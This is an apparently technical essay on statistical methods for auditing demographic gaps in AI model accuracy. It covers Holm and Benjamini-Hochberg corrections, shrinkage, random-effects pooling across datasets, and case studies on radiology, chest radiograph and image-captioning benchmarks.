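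In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology*. They wrote eight versions of each patient's history, differing only in the patient's sex (two options) and racial or ethnic group (four options). The models received each history with either a description of the imaging findings (the text-only condition) or the images themselves (the vision condition). Each model answered every version three times under each of three prompts: a basic one, one asking it to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results (self-consistency), and one asking it to think step by step (chain of thought).

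The images were the same in all eight versions, so the gaps show how the models react to the word "male" or "female" in the history, not how well they read scans of men and women.

Three models, four groups and three prompts give 36 sex comparisons in each condition. The next table compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance.

| Comparison | Tests | Expected by chance | Significant |
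|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, text-only | 36 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Sex, vision | 36 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Race or ethnicity, text-only | 108 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Race or ethnicity, vision | 108 | 5.4 | 6 |
| All | 288 | 14.4 | 14 |

The only two significant sex gaps in the text-only condition are Gemini's, and they have opposite signs: +3.5 points for Black patients with the basic prompt and −3.6 points for White patients with self-consistency. Averaged over all groups and prompts, every model's sex gap is between −0.4 and +0.4 points in both conditions.

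Horiuchi and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons because, they say, the study was exploratory and a strict correction might hide real differences. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the biases, but still conclude that the models "exhibited racial and sex biases". The counts don't support that conclusion, but they don't rule out bias either. The 95% margin on one of Gemini's text-only gaps is about 3 points, so a true gap of a point or two within one group could easily go undetected.

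Both significant sex gaps in the vision condition favour women, and both concern Hispanic patients with the basic prompt (−2.1 points for Claude and −3.1 for Gemini). GPT-5's gap for the same group and prompt was −2.0 (p = 0.10). If the three models' errors are independent, the combined p-value is about 0.0007, which is small even allowing for the 24 combinations of group, prompt and condition. But with the other two prompts, the same gap ranged from −1.0 to +1.6 points, and picking out a pattern after reading the table amounts to running many tests. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing subgroups to test in this way. Testing the same gap on new cases would settle whether it is systematic.

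The study also suggests that chain-of-thought prompting may reduce bias, because ten of the significant results came from the basic prompt, four from self-consistency and none from chain of thought. But three of the ten depend on one unusually high figure, Gemini's 28.9% accuracy on Hispanic women with the basic prompt, so the results are not independent. A fairer count uses the six combinations of model and condition. Four of the six have a significant result with the basic prompt, and none do with chain of thought (p = 0.06, Fisher's test). Three of the text-only sex gaps with chain of thought also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06 to 0.08), all in favour of men.

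### Holm's correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. In Sture Holm's improved version from 1979, the evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that gap and all later ones as not significant.

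Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose that $m_0$ of the gaps are truly zero. When the procedure first reaches one of these, at least $m_0$ tests remain, so the limit is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the p-values for these $m_0$ gaps falls below $0.05/m_0$ is at most $m_0 \times 0.05/m_0$, or 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995) limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for an audit of many groups. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and flags every gap up to that rank. About $0.05k$ of the $m$ tests would pass this threshold by chance, which is 5% of the $k$ flagged gaps.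 The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

The table applies both procedures to the 27 zero-shot gaps from Xiang and colleagues, showing the eight smallest p-values.

| Rank | Gap | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniCPM-o, VisoGender, two people | <0.0001 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | Phi-3.5-vision, VisoGender, two people | <0.0001 | 0.0019 | 0.0037 |
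| 3 | MiniCPM-o, VisoGender, one person | <0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | Idefics3, COCOBias | <0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0074 |
| 5 | Phi-3.5-vision, VisoGender, one person | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 0.0093 |
| 6 | Phi-3.5-vision, VisualCoT | 0.0031 | 0.0023 | 0.0111 |
| 7 | Qwen-VL, COCOBias | 0.006 | 0.0024 | 0.0130 |
| 8 | Qwen-VL, VisoGender, two people | 0.06 | 0.0025 | 0.0148 |

All seven gaps that were significant when tested alone remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but only four do under Holm's. The VisualCoT p-value is an upper limit, so that gap might also pass Holm's procedure if the individual scores were available. In the radiology study, the smallest p-value is 0.02, and no result remains significant under either procedure.

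The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits screening, where the evaluator wants a list of gaps to investigate and can tolerate a few false leads. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) used a related method on 58 groups in the COMPAS reoffending data and limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, to 10%. If a model has no true gaps, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging anything, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes. In that case, Benjamini-Hochberg is as protective as Holm's procedure.

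A public claim that a particular model is biased on a particular task needs Holm's correction, because readers will take each claim on its own. Cherian and Candès also require the stricter guarantee for certifying groups as adequately served, since they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. But a developer's claim that *every* gap is below 5 points needs no correction, because all the equivalence tests have to pass, and if any true gap is 5 points or more, its own test has at most a 5% chance of passing.

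A correction for multiple tests must cover every test that was run, including the unreported ones. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied this rule to a ranking of nine language models. Such a ranking has eight gaps between neighbours, but nine models form 36 pairs. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant. Naming a few comparisons in advance keeps the count down, and *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, corrects only across a list fixed beforehand. If someone had predicted Qwen-VL's COCOBias gap before the study, its p-value of 0.006 would have needed no correction.

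### Why absolute and worst-group gaps run too high

A signed gap is right on average. If there is no true gap, measurements of +4 and −4 points are equally likely and cancel out. Their absolute values are both 4, so an unsigned score is too high on average. If the measured gap is normally distributed around zero, its average absolute value is

$$\text{SE} \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80 \times \text{SE}$$

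If a model is right 90% of the time on both genders, the gap measured on 119 images per gender has a standard error of 3.9 points and an average absolute size of 3.1 points. With only five images per gender, as in each VisoGender occupation, the average absolute gap would be about 13 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this with Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as the absolute value, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. If $D$ is the measured gap and $\delta$ the true one, then

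$$E|D| \geq |E(D)| = |\delta|$$

The excess fades when the true gap is several standard errors wide, because sampling variation then rarely changes its sign.

Even when a model is equally accurate for every group, the expected difference between the best and worst measured accuracies grows with the number of groups. With 119 images per group and 90% true accuracy everywhere, it is 3.1 points for two groups, 5.7 for four and 7.8 for eight. Dividing the original 238 images among eight groups raises it to roughly 16 points. A model can therefore look less fair by race and gender together than by gender alone only because there are more groups and each is smaller.

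The smallest groups also tend to have both the best and the worst results. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, re-examined death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the trusts with the highest and lowest rates. The results were consistent with small trusts varying more by chance. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, found a similar case with a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos. The largest gap in wrongful flags between language groups was 8 points, but it came from two errors on 12 videos in one group and four on 46 in the other. Testing only that gap would ignore that it had been chosen for being the largest, so they tested every pair of groups with Holm's correction and found no significant difference.

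Lum and colleagues' remedy is to measure the variance of accuracy between groups and subtract the part that sampling variation contributes. With $K$ groups, measured accuracies $Y_k$ and standard errors $\hat\sigma_k$, the corrected variance is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

For two genders, this is half the squared gap minus half the gap's squared standard error. If the measured gap is 5 points and its standard error is 3.9, the difference between the two squares is 25 − 15.2 = 9.8, and the square root gives a corrected gap of about 3.1 points. With the same standard error, a measured gap of 3 points gives a negative difference, which Lum and colleagues would set to zero.

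Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because resampling adds more sampling variation. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally served groups of 50 people. Even with the first correction, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero. With a double correction, which subtracts about twice the sampling variance, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time. On a census dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero.

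When there are only two groups, reporting the signed gap avoids the problem.

### Shrinkage

Corrections such as Holm's don't change the estimated gaps, but they raise the level of evidence needed to call a gap significant. The gaps that pass are therefore even more exaggerated than those that are significant without correction. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, prefer shrinkage, which moves the estimates towards each other and affects noisy estimates most.

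One version assumes that the true values for the groups follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If group $a$ has a measured value $Z_a$ with standard error $\sigma_a$, the shrunken estimate is

$$\hat\mu_a = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a - \mu)$$

The evaluator estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ from all the groups together. If true gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, a measured gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.0 when its standard error is 1.3 points, as with 1,065 images per gender at 90% accuracy, and to 2.1 when its standard error is 3.9 points.

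For the sex gaps in the radiology study, $\tau$ is about zero. Converting the 72 published p-values into distances from zero in standard errors gives an average squared distance of 0.9, compared with the 1 expected from chance alone. Shrinkage would therefore pull all 72 gaps to their common average, which is close to zero.

### Structured regression for very small groups

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) developed a form of shrinkage for groups with fewer than 25 observations. One of their test sets contains 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients, but only six are for Hispanic women over 80. Their method estimates accuracy for that group partly from data on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

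The method describes each group $a$ with a list of features $\phi^a$. These include its race, age band and gender, an indicator for the exact combination, and averages of relevant facts such as earlier hospital visits. It then chooses coefficients $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The first term favours estimates close to the measured values and gives less weight to noisy groups. The second penalises large coefficients. With $\lambda = 0$, the method returns the raw accuracies, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gives every group the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest.

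On the diabetes data, structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. Simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to compute confidence intervals for them. Intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones, and their coverage was still close to the stated level. Some intervals remained very wide, and Herlihy and colleagues treat those results as inconclusive.

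*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea by using results from other organisations' tests of the same model. It needs only each group's average and size, which companies may share more readily than raw data. None of these experiments involved vision-language models. The approach also needs several groups, so it could help with gaps for 23 occupations but not with a single comparison of men and women.

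### When a small group really is worse served

Shrinkage can hide a real problem. Suppose that groups' true accuracies average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a model is right on six of ten images from one group. The formula gives the group's own result a weight of 0.22, so its estimated accuracy is 83.5%, which is 6.5 points below average instead of the observed 30.

If the group's true accuracy were 90%, the model would get six or fewer right only 1.3% of the time, so the raw result taken alone is good evidence of a problem. But if the model were tested on 32 groups, all with 90% true accuracy, it would do that badly on at least one of them 34% of the time. Shrinking the result is therefore appropriate if the evaluator found the group by searching, but it discounts the result too much if there was already reason to suspect that the model performs badly on this group.

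Hospital statisticians have the same dispute. Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues found in simulations that standard shrinkage can greatly reduce the power to detect hospitals with unusual death rates, especially small ones (*On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance*, 2014). They consider this a major concern because small hospitals may have less surgical experience. One of their alternatives sorts hospitals into clusters with separate averages, so a poor performer's estimate isn't necessarily pulled towards the average of all hospitals.

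Shrinkage also conflicts with what Himmelreich and colleagues call minimal justice, the requirement that the standard not be lower for some groups. In the example above, a rule that flags any shrunken estimate below 85% would flag a group with 1,000 images if its raw accuracy fell below 84.8%, but a group with ten images only if it fell below 67%. A small group also needs a larger shortfall to reach statistical significance, so going back to testing raw estimates doesn't remove the conflict.

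A shrunken estimate is usually the better guess at the size of a gap, but evaluators should not use it to conclude that a small group has no gap. They should publish the raw counts and an interval beside it. *KAISEN* flags groups that are too small to test and does not treat the missing result as evidence of equal performance. If the model seems to perform badly on a small group, the next step is to collect new images of that group and test only that gap. This test needs no correction for the earlier search because the new images were not used to choose the group.

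## Which gaps persist across datasets

Testing on images from another dataset can also show whether a gap comes from the model or only from the first dataset. Datasets differ in their photograph sources, labelling rules and mix of questions, and any of these can create a gap that doesn't appear elsewhere. A small p-value doesn't rule this out, because it only accounts for chance variation among images from the same source.

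Suppose a model's true gap averages zero across datasets but varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 1,065 images per gender and 90% accuracy, an evaluator would find a significant gap in 44% of datasets. With 10,000 images per gender, this rises to 78%, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of each dataset's own gap. But with 1,065 images per gender, two datasets would both show a significant gap in the same direction only about 9% of the time, and three would about 2% of the time.

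### One model or many

Testing six models on the same images does not repeat the experiment six times. If the models' gaps have the same standard error and a correlation of $r$ with each other, the average of $m$ gaps has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} \times \sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}}$$

If the models' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging six models reduces a standard error of 3.9 points to 3.0. Adding more models can't reduce it below 2.8, which is the standard error from averaging one model's results on two independent sets of images. A confounder in the images doesn't average out if it affects every model in the same way.

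Testing more models helps show whether they share a disparity. On VisoGender's one-person images, CLIP was 14 points more accurate on women (a gap of −14) and SLIP was 14 points more accurate on men (+14). Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. These results refute the claim that vision-language models in general are more accurate on women, but not the claim that CLIP is, because SLIP's errors are not evidence about CLIP's. Only testing CLIP on new images could show whether its gap persists.

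### Predicting the direction

The evaluator can use one dataset to predict a gap and another to test the prediction. The prediction should name the model, the prompt, the rule for scoring neutral answers and the direction of the gap. Fixing the direction allows a one-sided test, so the gap in the second dataset has to exceed 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. That gap is also a fairer estimate of the true gap, because nobody picked it for being large.

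A second dataset can show whether a gap persists only if it is large enough. Each model's reversal between COCOBias and DCI depended on a single DCI photograph, so the reversals were not failed replications. If Qwen-VL's true error rates on DCI matched those on COCOBias, detecting its 0.94-point gap with 80% power would take roughly 800 images per gender, rather than the 119 that Xiang and colleagues had.

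*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that counting significant results across datasets is unreliable, because false alarms accumulate as datasets are added. It instead tests whether an effect exists in at least $u$ of $N$ datasets. In the version that allows for dependent datasets, the evaluator sorts the p-values and multiplies the $u$-th smallest by $N-u+1$ to get the test's p-value. If fewer than $u$ datasets had a real effect, at least $N-u+1$ would have none, and the $u$-th smallest p-value could be low only if at least one of those datasets had a low p-value by chance.

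Idefics3 made more errors on women in all four of its right-or-wrong tests. The one-sided p-values are below 0.001 for COCOBias, 0.056 for two-person VisoGender, 0.25 for DCI and 0.5 for one-person VisoGender. The adjusted p-value for a disparity in at least one test is still below 0.001, but for a disparity in at least two it is 0.17 (3 × 0.056). The results therefore establish a disparity in only one of the four tests, even though all four gaps are in the same direction.

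### Pooling three datasets

A random-effects model estimates the average gap and how much the true gap varies between datasets. For dataset $k$, it writes the measured gap as

$$y_k = \mu + u_k + e_k$$

where $\mu$ is the average true gap, $u_k$ is the dataset's own departure from it, with standard deviation $\tau$, and $e_k$ is sampling error, with standard error $s_k$. The pooled gap weights each dataset by $1/(s_k^2+\tau^2)$. A large $\tau$ makes the weights more equal, because even a huge dataset then provides only one draw of $u_k$.

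In an invented example, a model has gaps of +3, +5 and +7 points on three datasets, each with a standard error of 1.3 points. The weights are equal, so the pooled gap is +5 points. The variance of the three gaps is 4. Subtracting the sampling variance of 1.3², or 1.7, leaves 2.3 for $\tau^2$, so the estimated standard deviation of the true gap across datasets is 1.5 points. The standard error of the pooled gap is $\sqrt{4/3}$, or about 1.2 points.

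| Estimate | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gap | assumes one true gap everywhere | +3.5 to +6.5 |
| Pooled gap | random effects, normal distribution | +2.7 to +7.3 |
| Pooled gap | random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 0.0 to +10.0 |
| Gap in a new dataset | normal distribution | +1.3 to +8.7 |
| Gap in a new dataset | Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter | −19 to +29 |

The Hartung-Knapp interval is wider because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the variation from only three datasets. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, found that the method generally performs well, except when study sizes are very unequal. That exception might apply here, since COCOBias has 1,065 images per gender and DCI has 119.

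The last two rows are prediction intervals, which give a range for the true gap in a new, similar dataset. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed them because the average alone can hide large differences between studies. Their formula is

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of datasets and $t_{K-2}$ is the 97.5% point of a t distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom. With three datasets that multiplier is 12.7, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. The normal interval looks more useful, but it treats $\tau$ as known, and with only three values the true standard deviation could easily be several times the calculated one.

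Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) caution in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many analyses. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all true effects, but some cover far fewer. Three datasets can therefore support a claim about the gap's direction but can hardly predict the gap in a fourth. If ten datasets had the same average and spread, the Higgins formula would give a prediction interval of +1.2 to +8.8.

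If the evaluator first noticed the disparity in the dataset with the +7 gap, the pooled estimate is probably too high, and the +4 average of the other two datasets is the better estimate. The datasets should also share a task and a scoring rule, because an average of pronoun errors and neutral captions would not measure either one.

### Object recognition on COCO and Visual Genome

Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023), a team at Meta unconnected with VisoGender, made an early attempt to check gaps across datasets. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, they tested whether CLIP and two models built on it, Detic and LSeg, recognised objects such as neckties equally well in images of men and women. They used average precision. For neckties, the evaluator ranks the images by the model's score for "necktie", calculates the share of images with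 neckties from the top of the ranking down to each image that has one, and averages those shares.

Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, supplied 25,215 images and 408 concepts, with about twice as many images of men as of women. COCO supplied 1,412 images and 76 object classes. Among objects found in both datasets, the researchers identified 20 for CLIP and 15 for Detic whose gaps exceeded 5 points in the same direction in both. They took this as evidence that the disparities were not specific to one dataset.

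The rule excludes small gaps and gaps that change direction, and it offers some protection against the quirks of one set of labels. It does not control for chance, because the fixed 5-point limit does not account for the standard error. The researchers required each COCO object to appear in at least 100 training images, but they tested on the validation set, which is about one twenty-fourth the size, so an object that just qualified might appear in only four test images. If there were no true gaps and the standard errors were 10 points on COCO and 5 on Visual Genome, about 10% of objects, or seven of 76, would still pass. Chance would produce just as many objects with large gaps in opposite directions, so their number is a useful comparison.

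The datasets are not independent either. According to *Visual Genome* (2016), all of the Visual Genome dataset's images come from COCO's pool of 328,000. If the dataset drew on that pool evenly, it would include about a third of the COCO test images.

A more serious problem is that average precision depends on how common an object is. If a share $\alpha$ of images contains the object, and the model detects it in a share TPR of those images and wrongly reports it in a share FPR of the others, then

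$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a model detects 80% of neckties and wrongly reports one in 5% of images without them, for both men and women. If 20% of the men and 5% of the women wear neckties, precision is 80% for men and 46% for women. A gap in the same direction would appear in any dataset where a larger share of men than women wear neckties, so agreement between datasets doesn't rule out this difference in frequency as the cause.

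Hall, Chern and colleagues, an overlapping team, found this problem within weeks in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023). They removed the shared images from COCO, added bootstrap intervals and fixed the ratio of images with and without each object at 1 to 5 for both genders. On Visual Genome, CLIP's advantage on women for umbrellas, dresses and hair shrank or disappeared, and the gaps for earrings and helmets changed sign. Both datasets also showed an average gap in favour of men across all concepts, which the original method had hidden.

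Some of the remaining gaps probably come from labels. Visual Genome's annotators labelled hair ties as neckties much more often in images of women, and COCO's "tie" category included decorative ties around women's waists. A model that recognises only ordinary neckties would do worse on women in both datasets. Repeating a test across datasets cannot remove the effect of this or any other spurious feature they share.

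### Underdiagnosis on chest radiographs

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They mainly tested CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained on chest radiographs and their written reports, and found similar results with a second model.

| Dataset | Location | Patients | Images of men | Images of women |
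|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 61,927 | 186,469 | 170,698 |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 64,925 | 132,625 | 90,833 |
| NIH | Bethesda | 30,805 | 63,340 | 48,780 |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 67,590 | 80,856 | 79,880 |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 5,323 | 3,096 | 2,227 |

Only MIMIC and CheXpert record race. MIMIC has 55,611 images of Black patients and 218,037 of white patients, while CheXpert has 11,999 and 125,990.

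The main measure was underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model wrongly marks as healthy. On MIMIC, it was higher for women than for men, higher for Black patients than for other racial groups, and higher still for Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report that the disparities persisted on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr.

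This is better evidence against chance than one large dataset could provide, at least for the direction of the sex gap. The MIMIC results need more caution, because CheXzero was trained on MIMIC and the reported group sizes match the full dataset, including training images. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional supervised model on MIMIC's test set but generally larger ones on the other datasets.

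The gaps for individual diseases are much less certain. On PadChest, 31 of the 48 findings Yang and colleagues examined had a sex gap above 5 points. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is far too narrow, because the finding had only 102 images, and the usual formula gives a margin of at least 8 points on each side however those images divide between men and women. With 51 images per sex and a 30% miss rate for both, chance alone would produce a gap above 5 points more than half the time.

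The comparison with radiologists has a similar weakness. On 666 CheXpert images, the model matched or outperformed three radiologists at detecting three conditions, but had larger gaps in underdiagnosis than the radiologists' average. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central chest), the reported p-value for sex is about $10^{-131}$, which is implausible for 666 images. A rank-sum test needs many values on each side to produce a p-value that small, and those values are probably the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. If so, the p-value means only that the model's gap was larger than the radiologists' in about 81% of pairs of resamples, and drawing more resamples would lower the p-value without any new patient data.

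Race comparisons use even fewer people. If the test set has the same mix as CheXpert overall, it contains about 36 images of Black patients, of which about 15 show women. Underdiagnosis can be measured only on patients who have the disease, which reduces these numbers further.

The study largely meets the first of the four premises for the direction of the sex gap, but not for particular diseases. It does not meet the second, because groups with higher underdiagnosis tended to have lower overdiagnosis, a pattern that different thresholds would produce even if the model separated patients with and without disease equally well in every group. Adding the patient's demographic group to the prompt also reduced the disparities for some conditions, but not for pneumonia.

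It meets the third premise only in part. Comparing only ill patients prevents unequal disease rates from directly creating a gap, but the groups may still differ in disease severity, image quality or radiograph angle. The 2026 chest radiograph study, which balanced its images by sex and diagnosis, found no clear sex gap in AUC, though it tested different models. The fourth premise holds better for the repeated "no finding" result than for the largest of 48 gaps on PadChest.

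### Pronouns and hairstyles in FHIBE

Researchers can use FHIBE to test models on people who reported their own pronouns. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces the dataset. A team at Sony AI led the project, which collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The participants consented and were paid. About 45% of the images come from Africa, whereas COCO's come mostly from North America and Europe, so FHIBE is useful for checking whether a gap found on web photographs persists.

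FHIBE has about six images for each main participant. If a model's scores on two images of the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the dataset would give only as much statistical precision as about 2,900 independent images. Evaluators should therefore resample by person rather than by image.

In one of two accuracy tests on vision-language models, CLIP misgendered people more often when their hair did not fit the stereotype for their pronouns, such as people with long hair who use "he". In the other, BLIP-2 gave the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". That ratio could mean a gap of a few percentage points or dozens.

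BLIP-2 was more accurate on men in the FHIBE test but more accurate on women in one-person VisoGender images. For VisoGender, the model completed a caption, while the FHIBE test took pronouns from its answers to open questions about the person. The reversal could come from the images, the prompts or both, so it isn't clear evidence that the VisoGender gap fails to replicate.

Hairstyle may explain why gaps vary between datasets. Suppose a model misgenders 2% of people whose hair is stereotypical for their gender and 30% of people whose hair isn't, and these rates are the same for men and women. If 5% of the men and 20% of the women have non-stereotypical hair, the error rate is 3.4% for men and 7.6% for women, a gap of +4.2 points. A benchmark that keeps only people whose gender annotators found obvious would probably include fewer people with non-stereotypical hair and show a smaller gap.

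Other results concern stereotyped answers. BLIP-2 often gave answers such as "because she is a woman" when asked why a person was likeable. Questions about occupation sometimes produced stereotypes such as "prostitute" or "drug dealer", depending on the person's pronouns and ancestry. Questions about what crime a person had committed produced toxic answers more often for people who use "he". These are differences in how often certain answers appear, not in accuracy, though the answers may be more harmful than a wrong pronoun.

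CLIP's use of neutral labels falls between the two. It chose a label with unspecified gender for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". Xiang, Andrews and colleagues interpret this as treating men as the default. As with neutral captions, the scoring rule could reverse the gap. If neutral labels counted as wrong, accuracy would be at most 31% for people who use "he" and 62% for those who use "she". If they counted as right, it would be at least 69% and 38%.

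FHIBE's annotations can also help explain why datasets disagree. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues found that models for detecting people were more accurate on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET. One of the detectors did better when more of the body was visible, and among images with many visible body points they found no significant difference by skin tone. This suggests hidden body parts account for much of the disparity, but restricting the analysis to fewer images also reduced its power to detect one.
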